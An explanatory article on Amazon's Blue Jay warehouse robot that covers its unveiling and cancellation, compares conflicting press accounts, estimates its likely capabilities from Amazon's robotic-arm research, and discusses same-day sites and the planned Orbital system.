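# Amazon's Blue Jay warehouse robot and its cancellation

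## What was Blue Jay, and what happened to it?

Blue Jay was a warehouse robot that Amazon showed to the public in October 2025 and stopped using a few months later. It had several robotic arms hanging from a ceiling mount, and AI software that recognized items and coordinated the arms. The arms moved single products into and out of storage and grouped products that belonged in the same order or container. Amazon meant the robot for the small warehouses that handle its same-day deliveries and tested it at one site in South Carolina. In February 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon had dropped the robot in January, and Amazon then confirmed that it no longer used Blue Jay.

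### An order's path from shelf to door

Suppose a customer orders a phone charger and a bottle of shampoo. Both products arrived earlier at an Amazon building in a supplier's shipment, and a worker or a machine put each into a storage slot, which Amazon calls stowing. When the order comes in, a worker or a machine takes each item out of its slot. This is picking, and each item counts as one pick, so the order needs two. The slots may be far apart, so a worker or a machine then has to bring the items together in one container, which is consolidating. After that, the order is packed, labeled and sorted by destination.

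For most orders this happens in a fulfillment center, a large warehouse that stores goods and fills orders. Fortune (2024) described the final steps inside one in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee. A robotic arm called Robin used suction to lift parcels one at a time from a pile and set each on a low wheeled robot called Pegasus. The Pegasus robots drove to the exit docks, where workers loaded the orders onto a truck. The truck usually takes the parcels to other Amazon buildings, the last of which is a delivery station, where drivers collect them for delivery to customers.

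A same-day site cuts out most of that travel. It is a smaller building where Amazon stores, packs and sorts fast-selling goods. Amazon also calls it a sub-same-day (SSD) center, and Reuters' *Amazon sees faster delivery speeds with hi-tech driver eyeglasses, AI* (2025) described these sites as focused on delivery in a few hours or less. Space and time are both limited there, so a machine that does several jobs in one spot is attractive. Amazon wrote in its October announcement that Blue Jay combined three separate robotic stations into one workspace for picking, stowing and consolidating.

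Some later coverage wrongly called Blue Jay a packing robot, though packing was not on that list. heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* did so in both its headline and its text. According to KTVU's *Amazon unveils new AI technology to improve delivery efficiency*, Amazon officials said at the unveiling that the robots would handle the items while people could concentrate on packaging and other less repetitive work.

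### From the unveiling to Amazon's note

Amazon had at least a prototype of Blue Jay some weeks before it announced the robot. A picture credited to Amazon shows an engineer working on the robot at the company's Massachusetts facilities on 26 September 2025. Techgoondu's *Latest Amazon robotics push aims for efficiency, safety in warehouses* (2025) included the picture that November, with a caption calling the machine "prototype robotics".

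Amazon unveiled Blue Jay on 22 October 2025 at Delivering the Future, its annual logistics technology event, in Milpitas, California. It displayed the robot in a delivery station there, alongside smart glasses for drivers and Project Eluna, an AI system that advises warehouse managers. Amazon wrote that Blue Jay was "already being tested in production" at one of its South Carolina facilities, meaning that the robot handled real goods in a running warehouse. The company did not name the building or say when the test began.

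News reports differed on how finished the robot was at that point. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, described Blue Jay as one of several technologies that Amazon was testing. Reuters reported that the robot was already in use in South Carolina and that Amazon planned to bring it to more facilities "in the coming months", especially sub-same-day sites. Amazon's written announcement gave a vaguer timeline, in which Blue Jay would become a core technology for same-day sites "over time".

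Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told frontline employees from the stage that the new systems "are not experiments" and called them "real tools". CGTN's *Amazon turns to AI to streamline warehouse operations* (2025), which carried his remarks from the news agency AFP, described Blue Jay as "currently being tested".

According to Business Insider, Amazon stopped using the robot in January 2026 without announcing it at the time. The public learned of it from Business Insider's report, which *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months* (Sen, 2026) dates to Tuesday 17 February. Amazon spokesperson Terrence Clark gave Business Insider a statement about the company's habit of experimenting. Amazon then confirmed to the technology news site TechCrunch that it had stopped using the robot, and said the technology would be used in other projects.

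On 25 February, eight days after the report, Amazon added an update to the top of its October announcement, saying that it "is no longer utilizing Blue Jay in operations" and that the underlying technology will continue to support employees across its network. Amazon left the original text below the update, so the page still presents Blue Jay as a future core technology for same-day sites. Amazon did not say in the update when or why it stopped using the robot.

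### What Amazon confirmed and what rests on unnamed sources

Amazon has confirmed that it no longer uses Blue Jay and that it intends to keep using the technology developed for it. Clark told TechCrunch that "nearly all of the technologies are being carried over" and that Amazon was speeding up their use. This is a statement of intent from a company explaining a cancellation, and it doesn't specify which parts will be kept or where they will be used.

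Clark also called Blue Jay a prototype. Tangermann, in *Amazon's Shiny New Warehouse Robot Just Failed in Spectacular Style*, objected that Amazon had not mentioned this in its October press release, and TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* made the same complaint more mildly. The complaint is largely fair. In October, Amazon used the word "prototypes" for the dozens of versions its engineers had tried in digital twins (physics-based computer models for testing designs before building them), but not for the machine in South Carolina. It did disclose that the machine was being tested and was at a single facility, so a careful reader could have concluded that the design was not settled. But Brady's phrase "not experiments" suggested otherwise, and it is hard to reconcile with Clark's later explanation that Amazon is "always experimenting".

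Unnamed sources told Business Insider that the program ended in January because the system was costly, hard to manufacture and difficult to put into use. They also said that many of the project's staff moved to other robotics work. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) attributes all of these claims to Business Insider. Jacobs, in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, separates what Amazon said from what was reported, writing that Amazon "confirmed" that the technology would continue, while the program "reportedly" ended in January.

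Most of the many outlets that ran the story were retelling one article, so their number adds little to the evidence for the January date. The date is more credible because Amazon confirmed Business Insider's central claim. Business Insider's sources evidently knew about the project's end before Amazon made it public, so they would probably know the month as well. Clark did not dispute the date in either statement Tangermann quotes.

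In a later article about layoffs in the robotics unit, *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*, Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 March that Amazon had halted development of Blue Jay in January. Bensinger gave no source for the date, so it is unclear whether Reuters confirmed it independently or took it from earlier coverage.

The retellings also differ on what ended in January. Bensinger says development ended, Sen says the robot's operations did, and Jacobs says the program did. These could have ended on different days, since a company can switch off a test machine weeks before or after it closes the project. Amazon's update refers only to use "in operations". heise online alone puts the date at the end of January, so it is safer to say just "January".

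Some later articles give a later date for the cancellation. Thubron's *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit* reported in March 2026 that Amazon had shelved Blue Jay "last month". The news came out in February, but according to the reported chronology, the robot had already been out of use for at least two weeks.

### What "less than six months" measures

According to many headlines and summaries, Blue Jay lasted less than six months. That is true counting from its unveiling, but imprecise, since six months from that day would have been 22 April 2026.

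| Period, starting from the unveiling on 22 October 2025 | Days |
|---|---|
| To 1 January 2026, the earliest date for a January stop | 71 |
| To 31 January 2026, the latest date for a January stop | 101 |
| To Business Insider's report on 17 February 2026 | 118 |
| To Amazon's update on 25 February 2026 | 126 |

Amazon therefore withdrew the robot between ten and fifteen weeks after presenting it, and the public found out just under four months after the presentation. heise online confuses the two dates by reporting that Blue Jay stopped both "after only four months" and at the end of January, which was just over three months after the presentation.

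None of these figures measures how long Blue Jay worked. The South Carolina test was already running on 22 October, but its start date is not public, so nobody outside Amazon can calculate its length. If the robot ran without a long break until January, it worked for at least ten weeks. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* gives Blue Jay "less than six months on the job" by treating the October presentation as its first day of work, which Amazon's own announcement rules out. The robot may well have worked for less than six months, but the published dates cannot establish that.

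TechRadar is further off in reporting that the project lasted less than six months, because the same article says development alone took about a year. Amazon said in October that Blue Jay had gone "from concept to production in just over a year", compared with three years or more for earlier robots such as Robin. Including the ten weeks or more between the unveiling and the stop, the project lasted at least fourteen months.

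Sources disagree on whether Blue Jay took a year to develop. Jacobs says it took less than a year. Fox Business' *Amazon unveils high-tech eyeglasses, AI to boost efficiency of deliveries*, reporting from Milpitas, described it as a project that Brady had been working on "for years". Amazon's figure is the most specific, and Brady repeated it at the event, where CGTN reported the claim that AI had cut the time to design, build and deploy the robot by about two-thirds. But Amazon was using the figure to advertise its speed, and it did not explain what it counted as the concept stage. "For years" may refer to Brady's longer work on robotic arms, some of which could have fed into Blue Jay before the project had a name.

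## How did Blue Jay work, and how much could it handle?

Blue Jay's arms hung from an overhead track, gripped products by suction and moved them one at a time. Amazon said the robot could handle about 75% of the types of items it stores, but never published its speed, error rate or price. The company has released far more about its other robotic arms, including detailed research papers, and these give a fair idea of how Blue Jay probably handled an item.

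### Arms on an overhead track

Blue Jay's arms hung from a conveyor-like track and carried suction cups that could grasp objects of different sizes and shapes, according to RTTNews' *Amazon Unveils 'Blue Jay' Robot System And Smart Glasses For Workers*. Tomorrow's World Today gave nearly the same description, so the two outlets may have shared a source. Amazon mentioned neither the track nor the suction cups in the text of its announcement. A picture label on that page refers to "claws", which could be a joke about the bird or a loose word for grippers. Suction is more likely, since nearly all of Amazon's earlier arms use it to pick things up. It is unclear whether the arms slid along the track or hung from fixed points on it.

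Amazon wrote that Blue Jay had "multiple robotic arms" but did not say how many. Only the Association for Advancing Automation, a robotics trade group, gave a number, reporting that there were three. It did not explain where the figure came from, and its writer may have counted the arms in Amazon's pictures. Three arms would be plausible for a machine that replaced three stations, but that would not mean each arm had its own task.

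Amazon did not identify the three stations either. Broadnax, a journalist who covered the unveiling, quoted Brady calling Blue Jay "three assembly lines of robotics all in one", and added that the three tasks normally happen in separate zones of a same-day site. Several outlets, including RTTNews, listed the tasks as picking, sorting and consolidating, but Amazon listed stowing, a different job, instead of sorting.

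Amazon described Blue Jay's speed only by comparing it to a juggler whose balls are "tens of thousands of items", and gave no time period. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon melds AI with robotics and smart glasses to streamline deliveries* (2025) reported that the station could process thousands of items per day, a figure that does not appear in Amazon's announcement.

### What Amazon's earlier arms do

Amazon had four other well-known robotic arm systems when it presented Blue Jay. Two move sealed packages, and two move loose products, as Blue Jay did.

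| Robot | Handles | Task | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Packages | Lifts them from a conveyor onto mobile robots | Suction |
| Cardinal | Packages up to 50 pounds | Lifts them from a pile, reads the label and places them in carts | Suction |
| Sparrow | Single products | Moves them from containers into the right totes (plastic bins) | Suction |
| Vulcan | Single products | Stows them in fabric shelves and picks them out again | Paddles with conveyor belts for stowing, suction for picking |
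| Blue Jay | Single products | Picks, stows and consolidates them in one station | Suction, according to press reports |

Robin is the oldest and most thoroughly studied of Amazon's robotic arms. Amazon describes it as the first robotic arm its robotics unit deployed, and has since reported more than 1,000 Robin arms and over 2 billion sorted packages. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet was handling up to 6 million packages per day.

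Amazon took longer to develop robots that could handle loose products. When it showed Sparrow in November 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that handling individual items had stumped the company's roboticists for years. Amazon said Sparrow could handle millions of different products. Vulcan followed in 2025, with force sensors that measure how hard it is pushing or gripping so that it can work inside crowded shelf compartments.

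Amazon already had robots for all three of Blue Jay's tasks. Vulcan stows and picks items, and Sparrow gathers items into totes. Blue Jay was new because it did all three in one place, with several arms sharing the space.

### One item's path through the station

Amazon has documented only parts of Blue Jay's cycle. It said software coordinated the arms, and Brady told Inside Retail that his team trained the robot's foundation model (a large AI model trained broadly and then applied to many tasks) in simulation, where it could work out how to grasp things. Most of the detail below therefore comes from Robin and Vulcan, and Blue Jay may have worked differently. The phone charger from the order described earlier can serve as an example of the cycle.

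The cycle starts with finding the charger and choosing where to grip it. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) explains how Robin's software does this with packages. The software combines color images from a camera above the conveyor with depth images. A neural network outlines each package and labels its material, for example a rigid box or a soft bag. The software then generates many possible grips, each with a contact point, a gripper angle and a selection of the gripper's eight suction cups to switch on.

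A model trained on about 395,000 past picks estimates each grip's chance of success from measurements of the scene and the grip. The most useful measurements include the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how squarely they meet the surface. The software ranks the grips and checks them in order for reach and collisions, and the arm carries out the first one that passes.

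In a test of about 180,000 picks, this ranking raised Robin's success rate from 95.02% with hand-written rules to 96.20%, which removed almost a quarter of the failures. At 6 million picks a day, it would prevent about 70,000 failed attempts daily.

Loose products, such as chargers and shampoo bottles, are harder to pick than packages because they vary much more. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) studies an Amazon arm that lifts such products from cluttered piles. The paper's examples include heavy boxes, limp plastic bags, transparent containers, round bottles and books that a bad grip can damage. The researchers first trained their model to fill in hidden parts of images, using 343,000 unlabeled image sets from the running system. They then trained it on about 275,000 picks with known outcomes.

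The model scored 90.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, meaning it rated a random successful pick above a random failed one about 91% of the time. An older model built on measurements chosen by experts scored about 4 points lower. About 92% of picks succeeded in the main set, compared with about 81% in a smaller set with randomly chosen grips and more partly hidden items. These rates depend on how Amazon collected the samples and may not match everyday performance, but they suggest how much harder the job becomes when items lie on top of each other.

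Blue Jay's record on the next step, lifting the package, is also unpublished. Robin can fail at this step in three ways: the software finds no workable grip, the arm drops the package, or the cups take two packages at once. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, measured all three in test stations modeled on Robin's. They added a program that nudges a chosen grip into a better position, and compared 1 million picks with it to 1 million without it. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. The software still found no workable grip about 4.5% of the time, and double picks rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%, perhaps because a stronger grip also lifts more neighboring packages.

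A double pick would matter more for Blue Jay than for Robin, because an extra product in a container can end up in a customer's order. Vulcan's picking arm has a camera that films the suction cup as it grabs an item, so the software can check that the cup took only the right item.

The charger then has to travel to its destination without any arm hitting another. This was Blue Jay's most distinctive step, and Amazon's earlier research helps least with it. Robin's arm works alone, and Vulcan's designers laid out the two main machines at the stowing station's shelf so that they never cross horizontally. For the stowing arm, Amazon calculated about 300,000 collision-free paths in advance, which took less than ten minutes of cloud computing. During operation, the software looks up a suitable path and adjusts it within milliseconds. When several arms share a space, a stored path is safe only if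 the other arms stay out of it at that moment.

Outside Amazon, *cuArms* (2026) presents a planner for such shared stations, noting that several arms in one cell save floor space and raise throughput but need tight coordination to avoid collisions. *Diffusion-Guided Multi-Arm Motion Planning* (2025) tested another planner with four simulated arms around a bin. In 89 of 100 trials, all four arms completed their cycle without hitting each other or the ground. The test did not count knocked-over objects or collisions with the bin. A warehouse could not accept a failure in one cycle out of nine, but it also has simpler options than a research planner, such as letting only one arm at a time into the shared zone while the others wait.

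### What Vulcan's results suggest about placing items

If the charger has just arrived at the building, the arm must put it into storage. Amazon has not described how Blue Jay did this, but it has published detailed results for Vulcan. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a stowing robot with the gripper that Amazon presents as Vulcan's. A worker first checks each product and places it on a conveyor, which feeds a wall with 32 slots. Cameras photograph the fabric shelf, and software estimates how much room each compartment has, or would have if the robot pushed the contents together.

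The software then matches a product to a compartment. If a station has stowed N items in T seconds, and an attempt has a chance p of success, the expected rate after that attempt is

p × (N + 1) / (T + a) + (1 − p) × N / (T + b),

where a and b are the seconds that a successful and a failed attempt would take. The software looks for the match that raises this rate the most. A rotating foam disk turns the product to the right angle, and two paddles lined with conveyor belts take hold of it. Another machine pulls aside the elastic bands that keep the shelf's contents from falling out. Where necessary, a thin aluminum plank pushes the other products aside, and the belts then feed the new one in.

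Observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Product stowed correctly | 85.86% |
| Attempt failed, but the gripper kept hold of the product | 9.31% |
| Product fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Other defect, such as a product sticking out | 0.82% |
| Damage | 0.24% |

Full shelves caused many of the failed stows. The robot succeeded in 90.72% of attempts when the product went into free space, but in only 66.67% when the plank first had to make room. Combined with the published cycle times, these rates give about 290 successful stows per hour of stowing time when there was free space and about 156 when the plank had to make room. The same slowdown could affect any robot in a small building, where Amazon has a strong reason to fill storage tightly.

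Vulcan stowed 224 items per hour overall in March 2025, while people on the same floor stowed 243. At Vulcan's rate, one station working 20 hours would stow almost 4,500 items, so SiliconANGLE's "thousands of items per day" would not show that Blue Jay was faster than a single Vulcan station. If the drop rate was the same in March, the Vulcan station also dropped about ten items per hour.

These results don't transfer directly to Blue Jay. The elastic bands caused 19% of drops, more than anything else, and storage without bands would avoid that problem. But Vulcan's figures also come from products that a worker had already screened to keep out items such as liquids, so the shampoo in the example order would have gone to a person.

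### When an attempt failed

In Amazon's published designs, robots can retry after some failures, while others require a worker. If Vulcan fails to stow a product but still holds it, the station returns the product to the wall of slots for another attempt. The station can also send products out for a person to stow, and Vulcan is designed to identify products it cannot move and call for a worker. When Robin drops a package on its conveyor, the arm can try again. If the package lands elsewhere, a worker must intervene, and the package may block the station until then.

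Amazon came closest to describing the workers' role alongside Blue Jay when it said that employees could shift from repetitive tasks such as stowing to quality control and problem-solving. Some of those problems were presumably products that the arms had dropped or could not grip. How often that happened is one of the most important unknowns about the robot, since every call for help takes up a worker's time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) suggests that future robots could diagnose a jam or an unfamiliar item, then either retry differently or hand the problem to a worker with a precise report. That would shorten each interruption, but a person would still have to be nearby.

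### What merging the stations gains and risks

Amazon's main argument for the merged station was that it did more work in less space. Three separate stations each need their own floor area, safety barriers and conveyors. Mounting the robot on the ceiling also leaves more floor free for containers.

A merged station can also cut handovers. When picking and consolidating happen in different places, one machine sets the charger down, a conveyor carries it away, and another machine has to find and grip it again. Each extra grip adds a chance of failure. In a shared space, an arm could move the charger straight from its slot into the order's container. Stowing would still need its own grip, because the product may sit in storage for hours or days before anyone orders it. If every arm could do every task, Amazon could also have moved arms from stowing to picking when orders surged, though it never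 said that Blue Jay worked this way.

The drawback is that one fault can stop three tasks. With separate stations, picking can continue from the stock already in place when stowing jams. In a merged station, a broken arm may block the others, and a fault in the shared track or control software may halt everything. For example, if each task had a fault 2% of the time, independently of the others, separate stations would each run 98% of the time. A merged station that stopped for any fault would run only about 94% of the time (0.98 cubed). Maintenance is also harder if workers have to shut down every arm to reach one safely.

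Hudson and colleagues, working in the same Amazon unit, took nearly the opposite approach with Vulcan. They preferred several specialized machines to fewer general ones, because specialized machines can work in parallel and are more reliable at their own tasks. The wall of 32 slots also keeps the stowing arm supplied while other parts of the system catch up. Blue Jay could have kept some of these advantages if its arms had fixed roles and buffers between them. But the more it separated the tasks, the less space and handling it would have saved.

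### What "75% of item types" means

Amazon's 75% figure refers to the types of items "we store at our sites". SiliconANGLE applied it only to items stored at the South Carolina site, and RTTNews applied it to items that Amazon's sites normally process. The difference matters because a same-day site stocks a limited range of fast sellers, while a single large warehouse holds more than a million different products, according to Hudson and colleagues. A robot that can handle 75% of the items at one might handle a quite different share at the other.

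The figure is also suspiciously familiar. Amazon had used almost the same words for Vulcan earlier in 2025, when it said that the robot could pick and stow approximately 75% of the types of items in its fulfillment centers. Two machines with different grippers might reach the same share if the same heavy, bulky or fragile products defeat both. It is also possible that 75% was a rough estimate or a design goal, since the Vulcan team had set itself a target of 80% for stowing. Amazon did not explain how it arrived at either number. (The Association for Advancing Automation mentions yet another 75%, from a New York Times report on internal documents about automating Amazon's operations. That one is a goal for the whole company and has nothing to do with what Blue Jay could grip.)

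The 75% figure is a share of product types, not of units sold. Amazon didn't publish the share of units Blue Jay could handle, so it's unclear how much of a site's work the robot could take over. For example, if a site stocks 1,000 types of products, the robot can handle 750 of them. If the other 250 include popular items such as large drink packs and account for 40% of units sold, the robot can handle only 60% of the units customers buy. If those 250 types hardly sell, it might handle 95%.

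The 75% figure also isn't a success rate, because a robot that can pick a type of item may still drop it sometimes. If Blue Jay could handle 75% of units and placed them as reliably as Vulcan did in the 100,000 attempts, it would store only about 64% of all units on the first attempt without a person's help (0.75 × 0.8586). This is an illustration, and Blue Jay's real rate could have been much better or worse.

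The gap is easier to see in orders with several items. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each item in an order independently has a 75% chance of being one the robot can handle.

| Items in the order | Chance that the robot can handle all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 24% |

A three-item order would therefore need human help more often than not. Real orders are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, because people often buy similar things together. If the difficult products cluster in the same orders, more of the remaining orders will be fully automatic. Many same-day orders may also contain just one item. Still, a site with Blue Jay would have needed workers to stow and pick the products that the robot couldn't handle, and a way to combine those products with the ones it had picked. This manual work would have taken up some of the space that the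 merged station saved.

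## What kind of warehouse was Blue Jay built for, and what is to replace it?

Amazon intended Blue Jay for its same-day sites. According to Business Insider's unnamed sources, engineers designed the robot for one version of these sites, the Local Vending Machine (LVM), whose automation formed a single large structure. The same sources said Amazon is moving to a system called Orbital, made of smaller units that can fit buildings of different shapes. Little is public about either design, but the same-day sites are well documented.

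### Inside a same-day site

The fullest description of the same-day sites is in Phenomenal World's *The Apotheosis of Point of Sale Data* (2026), which draws on interviews with Amazon workers under pseudonyms. It gives the average site as about 220,000 square feet, little more than a quarter of the roughly 800,000 that Amazon's *Our Facilities* gives for a fulfillment center handling small goods. Each site stocks only the 100,000 to 150,000 products that sell fastest in its area, such as electronics accessories, household essentials and dry groceries. It would probably stock both the phone charger and the shampoo from the earlier example.

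Amazon had tried a smaller format before. Its Prime Now service, launched in 2014, delivered within one to two hours from very small sites with around 15,000 products each. Amazon closed the service in 2021 and at about the same time began building same-day sites, which deliver more slowly but offer more products.

A chain-link fence covered in black mesh divides each building in two. On one side, workers handle unpackaged goods behind security guards and metal detectors. On the other, drivers walk in and out to collect sealed parcels. One worker told Phenomenal World that the fence is there because of theft, since anyone handling loose merchandise can see what it is worth.

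Storage fills more than 80% of the building and is split into two areas. In the larger area, mobile robots move 1,000-pound stacks of shelves holding items that weigh under 20 pounds each. In the smaller one, which Amazon calls Very Narrow Aisles, workers in harnesses ride lifting machines as high as 40 feet to fetch bulky goods such as kitty litter. Most likely, Blue Jay would have handled the smaller items and people would have kept working in the tall aisles.

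These buildings have gone through three generations. In the first, people did everything, walking to the shelves with scanners and sorting the finished parcels by hand. The second added the mobile robots. The third added a tunnel that sticks a sorting label on each small parcel and a system that pushes the parcel toward the right driver's cart. As the article describes them, none of the three has a robotic arm that stows or picks single products, and Blue Jay would have added that ability.

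These sites run 23 hours a day, and drivers arrive in five main waves, each just after a deadline for getting parcels into the sorting system. A parcel that misses its deadline also misses its delivery window. If a picking station breaks down shortly before a deadline, many orders can be late, even if a technician gets it running again an hour later.

### More sites, faster delivery and more groceries

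Amazon had 46 same-day sites in 2023, when it announced that it would double the number in the United States in the "coming years" (Soper, 2023, *Amazon wants to stay on top of the $1.4 trillion ecommerce market*). By February 2026 it had 79, an increase of 72%, according to the Phenomenal World article. The article also cites an anonymous source who said Amazon plans to roughly double that number by 2027. This seems ambitious, since Amazon would have to open about 80 sites in under two years after adding 33 in the previous two or three.

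The expansion continued after Amazon dropped Blue Jay. In June 2026, the company said it would launch more than 25 such sites across Europe that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Amazon is also expanding by replacing or converting older buildings. In North Reno, Nevada, it closed a center dating from 2015 and is replacing it with a same-day site nearer the middle of the city, CRE Daily's *Logistics Modernization Reshapes Amazon Fulfillment Strategy* reports. In rural areas, it is turning existing delivery stations into "hybrid hubs" that also hold stock. This kind of growth makes equipment that can adapt to an existing building more valuable.

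Amazon is also asking more of the sites it has. In 2026 it introduced deliveries within one and three hours, which it fills from existing Same-Day sites. In May, Amazon set out how these fit with its other fast services:

| Service | Products on offer | Where the orders come from |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Now, about 30 minutes | Thousands, including fresh food | Specialized smaller locations |
| 1-hour and 3-hour delivery | More than 90,000 | Same-day sites |
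| Same-Day Delivery | Millions | Same-day sites and, presumably, larger warehouses |

No single site could hold the "millions" of products in the last row. Many probably come from ordinary fulfillment centers, whose orders often arrive within a day even though they pass through three buildings.

Urgent orders take more labor per package. A worker in the narrow aisles told Phenomenal World that one person there now handles only urgent orders, picking two to ten packages every half hour. The normal rate is about 100 an hour, so the urgent work is at least five times slower. A robot wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because an expensive machine kept for rush orders would also be idle much of the time.

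Groceries put a different kind of pressure on the sites. Amazon's gross sales of groceries and household essentials exceeded $100 billion in 2024, excluding Whole Foods and Amazon Fresh shops. In July 2026, Amazon said these categories were growing "meaningfully faster than the rest of the business". Yet it holds only 3% of the US grocery market, compared with Walmart's 21%, according to figures from the research firm Numerator cited in Drecksler's *Amazon's Project Kobe combines Walmart-style supercenters with robot warehouses*.

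Groceries matter to Amazon partly because they could change how people shop there. Customers typically come to the site for one or a few items, but the Phenomenal World article argues that Amazon wants them to fill a basket, as they would in a supermarket. Fuller baskets would have been harder for Blue Jay to handle, because the more items an order contained, the less likely the robot was to complete it without human help. Some groceries are also awkward to handle individually. One worker complained about having to stow twelve-packs of soda, which still count as small goods.

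Fresh food is the larger obstacle. Amazon began adding it to same-day delivery on a large scale in August 2025, in more than 1,000 US cities, and planned to reach 2,300 by the end of the year, according to CoStar News' *Amazon bets big on groceries in US logistics expansion* (2025). It met that target. Amazon said that where the service is available, nine of the ten bestselling same-day items are perishable. But as far as the Phenomenal World author knew in February 2026, the same-day sites stocked only dry groceries, and perishables came from a separate chain of refrigerated warehouses. An order for milk and a phone charger would then draw on two networks, which would give Amazon a reason to want a warehouse system that can store both in one place.

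In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close all its Fresh and Go shops, the same month it reportedly stopped Blue Jay. That left Whole Foods and same-day delivery as its main ways of selling groceries. In October, Amazon (2026) quoted its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that grocery was among several newer businesses "progressing encouragingly".

### The Local Vending Machine

According to Jacobs, Business Insider's sources described LVM warehouses as largely monolithic, with the automation built tightly into one massive structure. Blue Jay had to work inside that structure, which left little room to rearrange its hardware. The internal name suggests a building-sized machine that holds a neighborhood's most popular products and dispenses them on demand.

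The reports don't give an LVM's size, how it stored goods or how many Amazon built. Amazon's October 2025 announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, does not mention the LVM, so it is unclear whether the South Carolina test took place in one.

The 79 existing sites are probably not LVMs, even though some reports call the LVM an "older" same-day model. In the second and third generations that Phenomenal World describes, many separate mobile robots bring shelves across an open floor, whereas the LVM is one fixed structure. Nobody interviewed for that article mentions anything like an LVM. It was most likely a separate line of development that reached few buildings, if any, and that Amazon could drop without disrupting existing sites.

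A single large structure has advantages. Its designers can fix every distance in advance, so each storage slot is always in the same place. They can also pack goods closely, because the structure doesn't need aisles wide enough for people, and keep the route from slot to container short. This predictability removes some of the hardest problems in having several arms work side by side.

If the next building has different columns or doors, or a lower roof, engineers may have to redesign the whole machine, and changing one part can disturb the parts around it. Capacity also comes in large steps. A site that needs 20% more output can't easily add a fifth of an LVM, and a site that needs less output still has to pay for a whole one.

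### Why an overhead robot is hard to move

Hanging Blue Jay's arms from above saved floor space, but the support had to carry their weight and resist the sideways forces each time an arm sped up, stopped or turned. A floor-mounted arm needs a flat, solid piece of concrete, which nearly every warehouse has. Ordinary warehouse roofs have to carry their own weight, the weather, and fittings such as lights and sprinklers. Several heavy arms swinging at once would add a different kind of load, so engineers would have to check each roof and perhaps strengthen it.

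Stiffness matters as much as strength. Suppose a gripper hangs two meters below its mount, and a neighboring arm's swing tilts the mount by a quarter of a degree. The gripper then moves almost nine millimeters sideways. That may not matter when it is lifting a large flat box, but it could spoil the grip on a small charger or push a bottle against the edge of its compartment. These numbers are illustrative, since Amazon hasn't published Blue Jay's dimensions.

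Ceiling height is also a problem. An arm has a fixed reach, so its mount must sit at roughly the right distance above the containers. A same-day site with forty-foot shelves has enough headroom for engineers to hang a support at whatever height they need. But the room behind a shop may be too low for the arms to pass over a full container, and it may have pipes and air ducts where the track should go.

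Amazon could hang the arms from a steel frame standing on the floor instead of from the roof. The reports don't make clear whether Blue Jay hung from the building or from the LVM's structure. A frame would make the robot easier to move, but its legs would take up some of the floor space the overhead design was supposed to free, and workers would still have to take apart, rebuild and realign a large object.

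The software is probably the easier part to move. Amazon calculated the stored paths for Vulcan's stowing arm quickly, so calculating new paths for a new layout may not take long. But at every site, people have to spend time measuring the finished installation and making sure that the cameras and arms have matching positions for everything. This does not show that such difficulties were enough to end the project.

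### Orbital's smaller units

Business Insider's sources described Orbital as several smaller units that Amazon can combine in different ways and install faster than an LVM. Jacobs writes that this could let the company put compact picking systems, or micro-fulfillment centers, behind shops such as Whole Foods, particularly for chilled and perishable goods. Flex Cell, the robot that Amazon reportedly plans to develop for its next generation of warehouse hardware, would stand on the floor.

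Early internal timelines suggested that the first same-day site using Orbital might not open until 2027. That date comes from a single Business Insider article, which TechRepublic and another outlet retold. It is also an estimate of the earliest opening, and new warehouse systems often run late.

With smaller units, a breakdown takes out only part of a site's capacity. If a site had ten identical units that each worked 95% of the time and failed independently, it would have 95% of its capacity on average, the same as with one large machine that worked 95% of the time. But the large machine would leave the site with no capacity during the other 5%, whereas at least seven of the ten units would be running 99.9% of the time. A site with five daily deadlines can absorb a slightly slower hour much more easily than a complete stop.

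The working units' capacity is only useful if they hold the right products. If all the phone chargers are in the unit that has stopped, the other nine can't pick one. To avoid this, Amazon would have to spread its most popular products over several units, which uses up storage space. Orders with several items may also need goods from different units, and something then has to bring those goods together. Blue Jay's merged workspace was supposed to remove this kind of handover, so a modular warehouse may bring back some of the work the robot saved.

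A modular system suits chilled goods better than a single connected machine does. Amazon could insulate and cool a few units, leave the rest at room temperature, and add more cold units if demand grew. Cooling part of one machine would be harder because products, conveyors and arms would keep crossing between warm and cold zones. The public reports say that fresh food is one of Orbital's purposes but don't explain how Orbital would keep it cold.

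### Brittain Ladd's account

Brittain Ladd, a supply chain consultant and former Amazon executive, gave the first public account of Orbital some weeks before Business Insider's article. In a LinkedIn post that Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon pins grocery ambitions on Orbital platform* covered in January 2026, Ladd wrote that Amazon had cancelled the LVM and that Orbital was its replacement. He said Amazon had spent $612 million over five years trying to build an automated system that would pick groceries and other goods faster than anyone else in the industry. One source told him, "We are burning a lot of capital and we aren't delivering."

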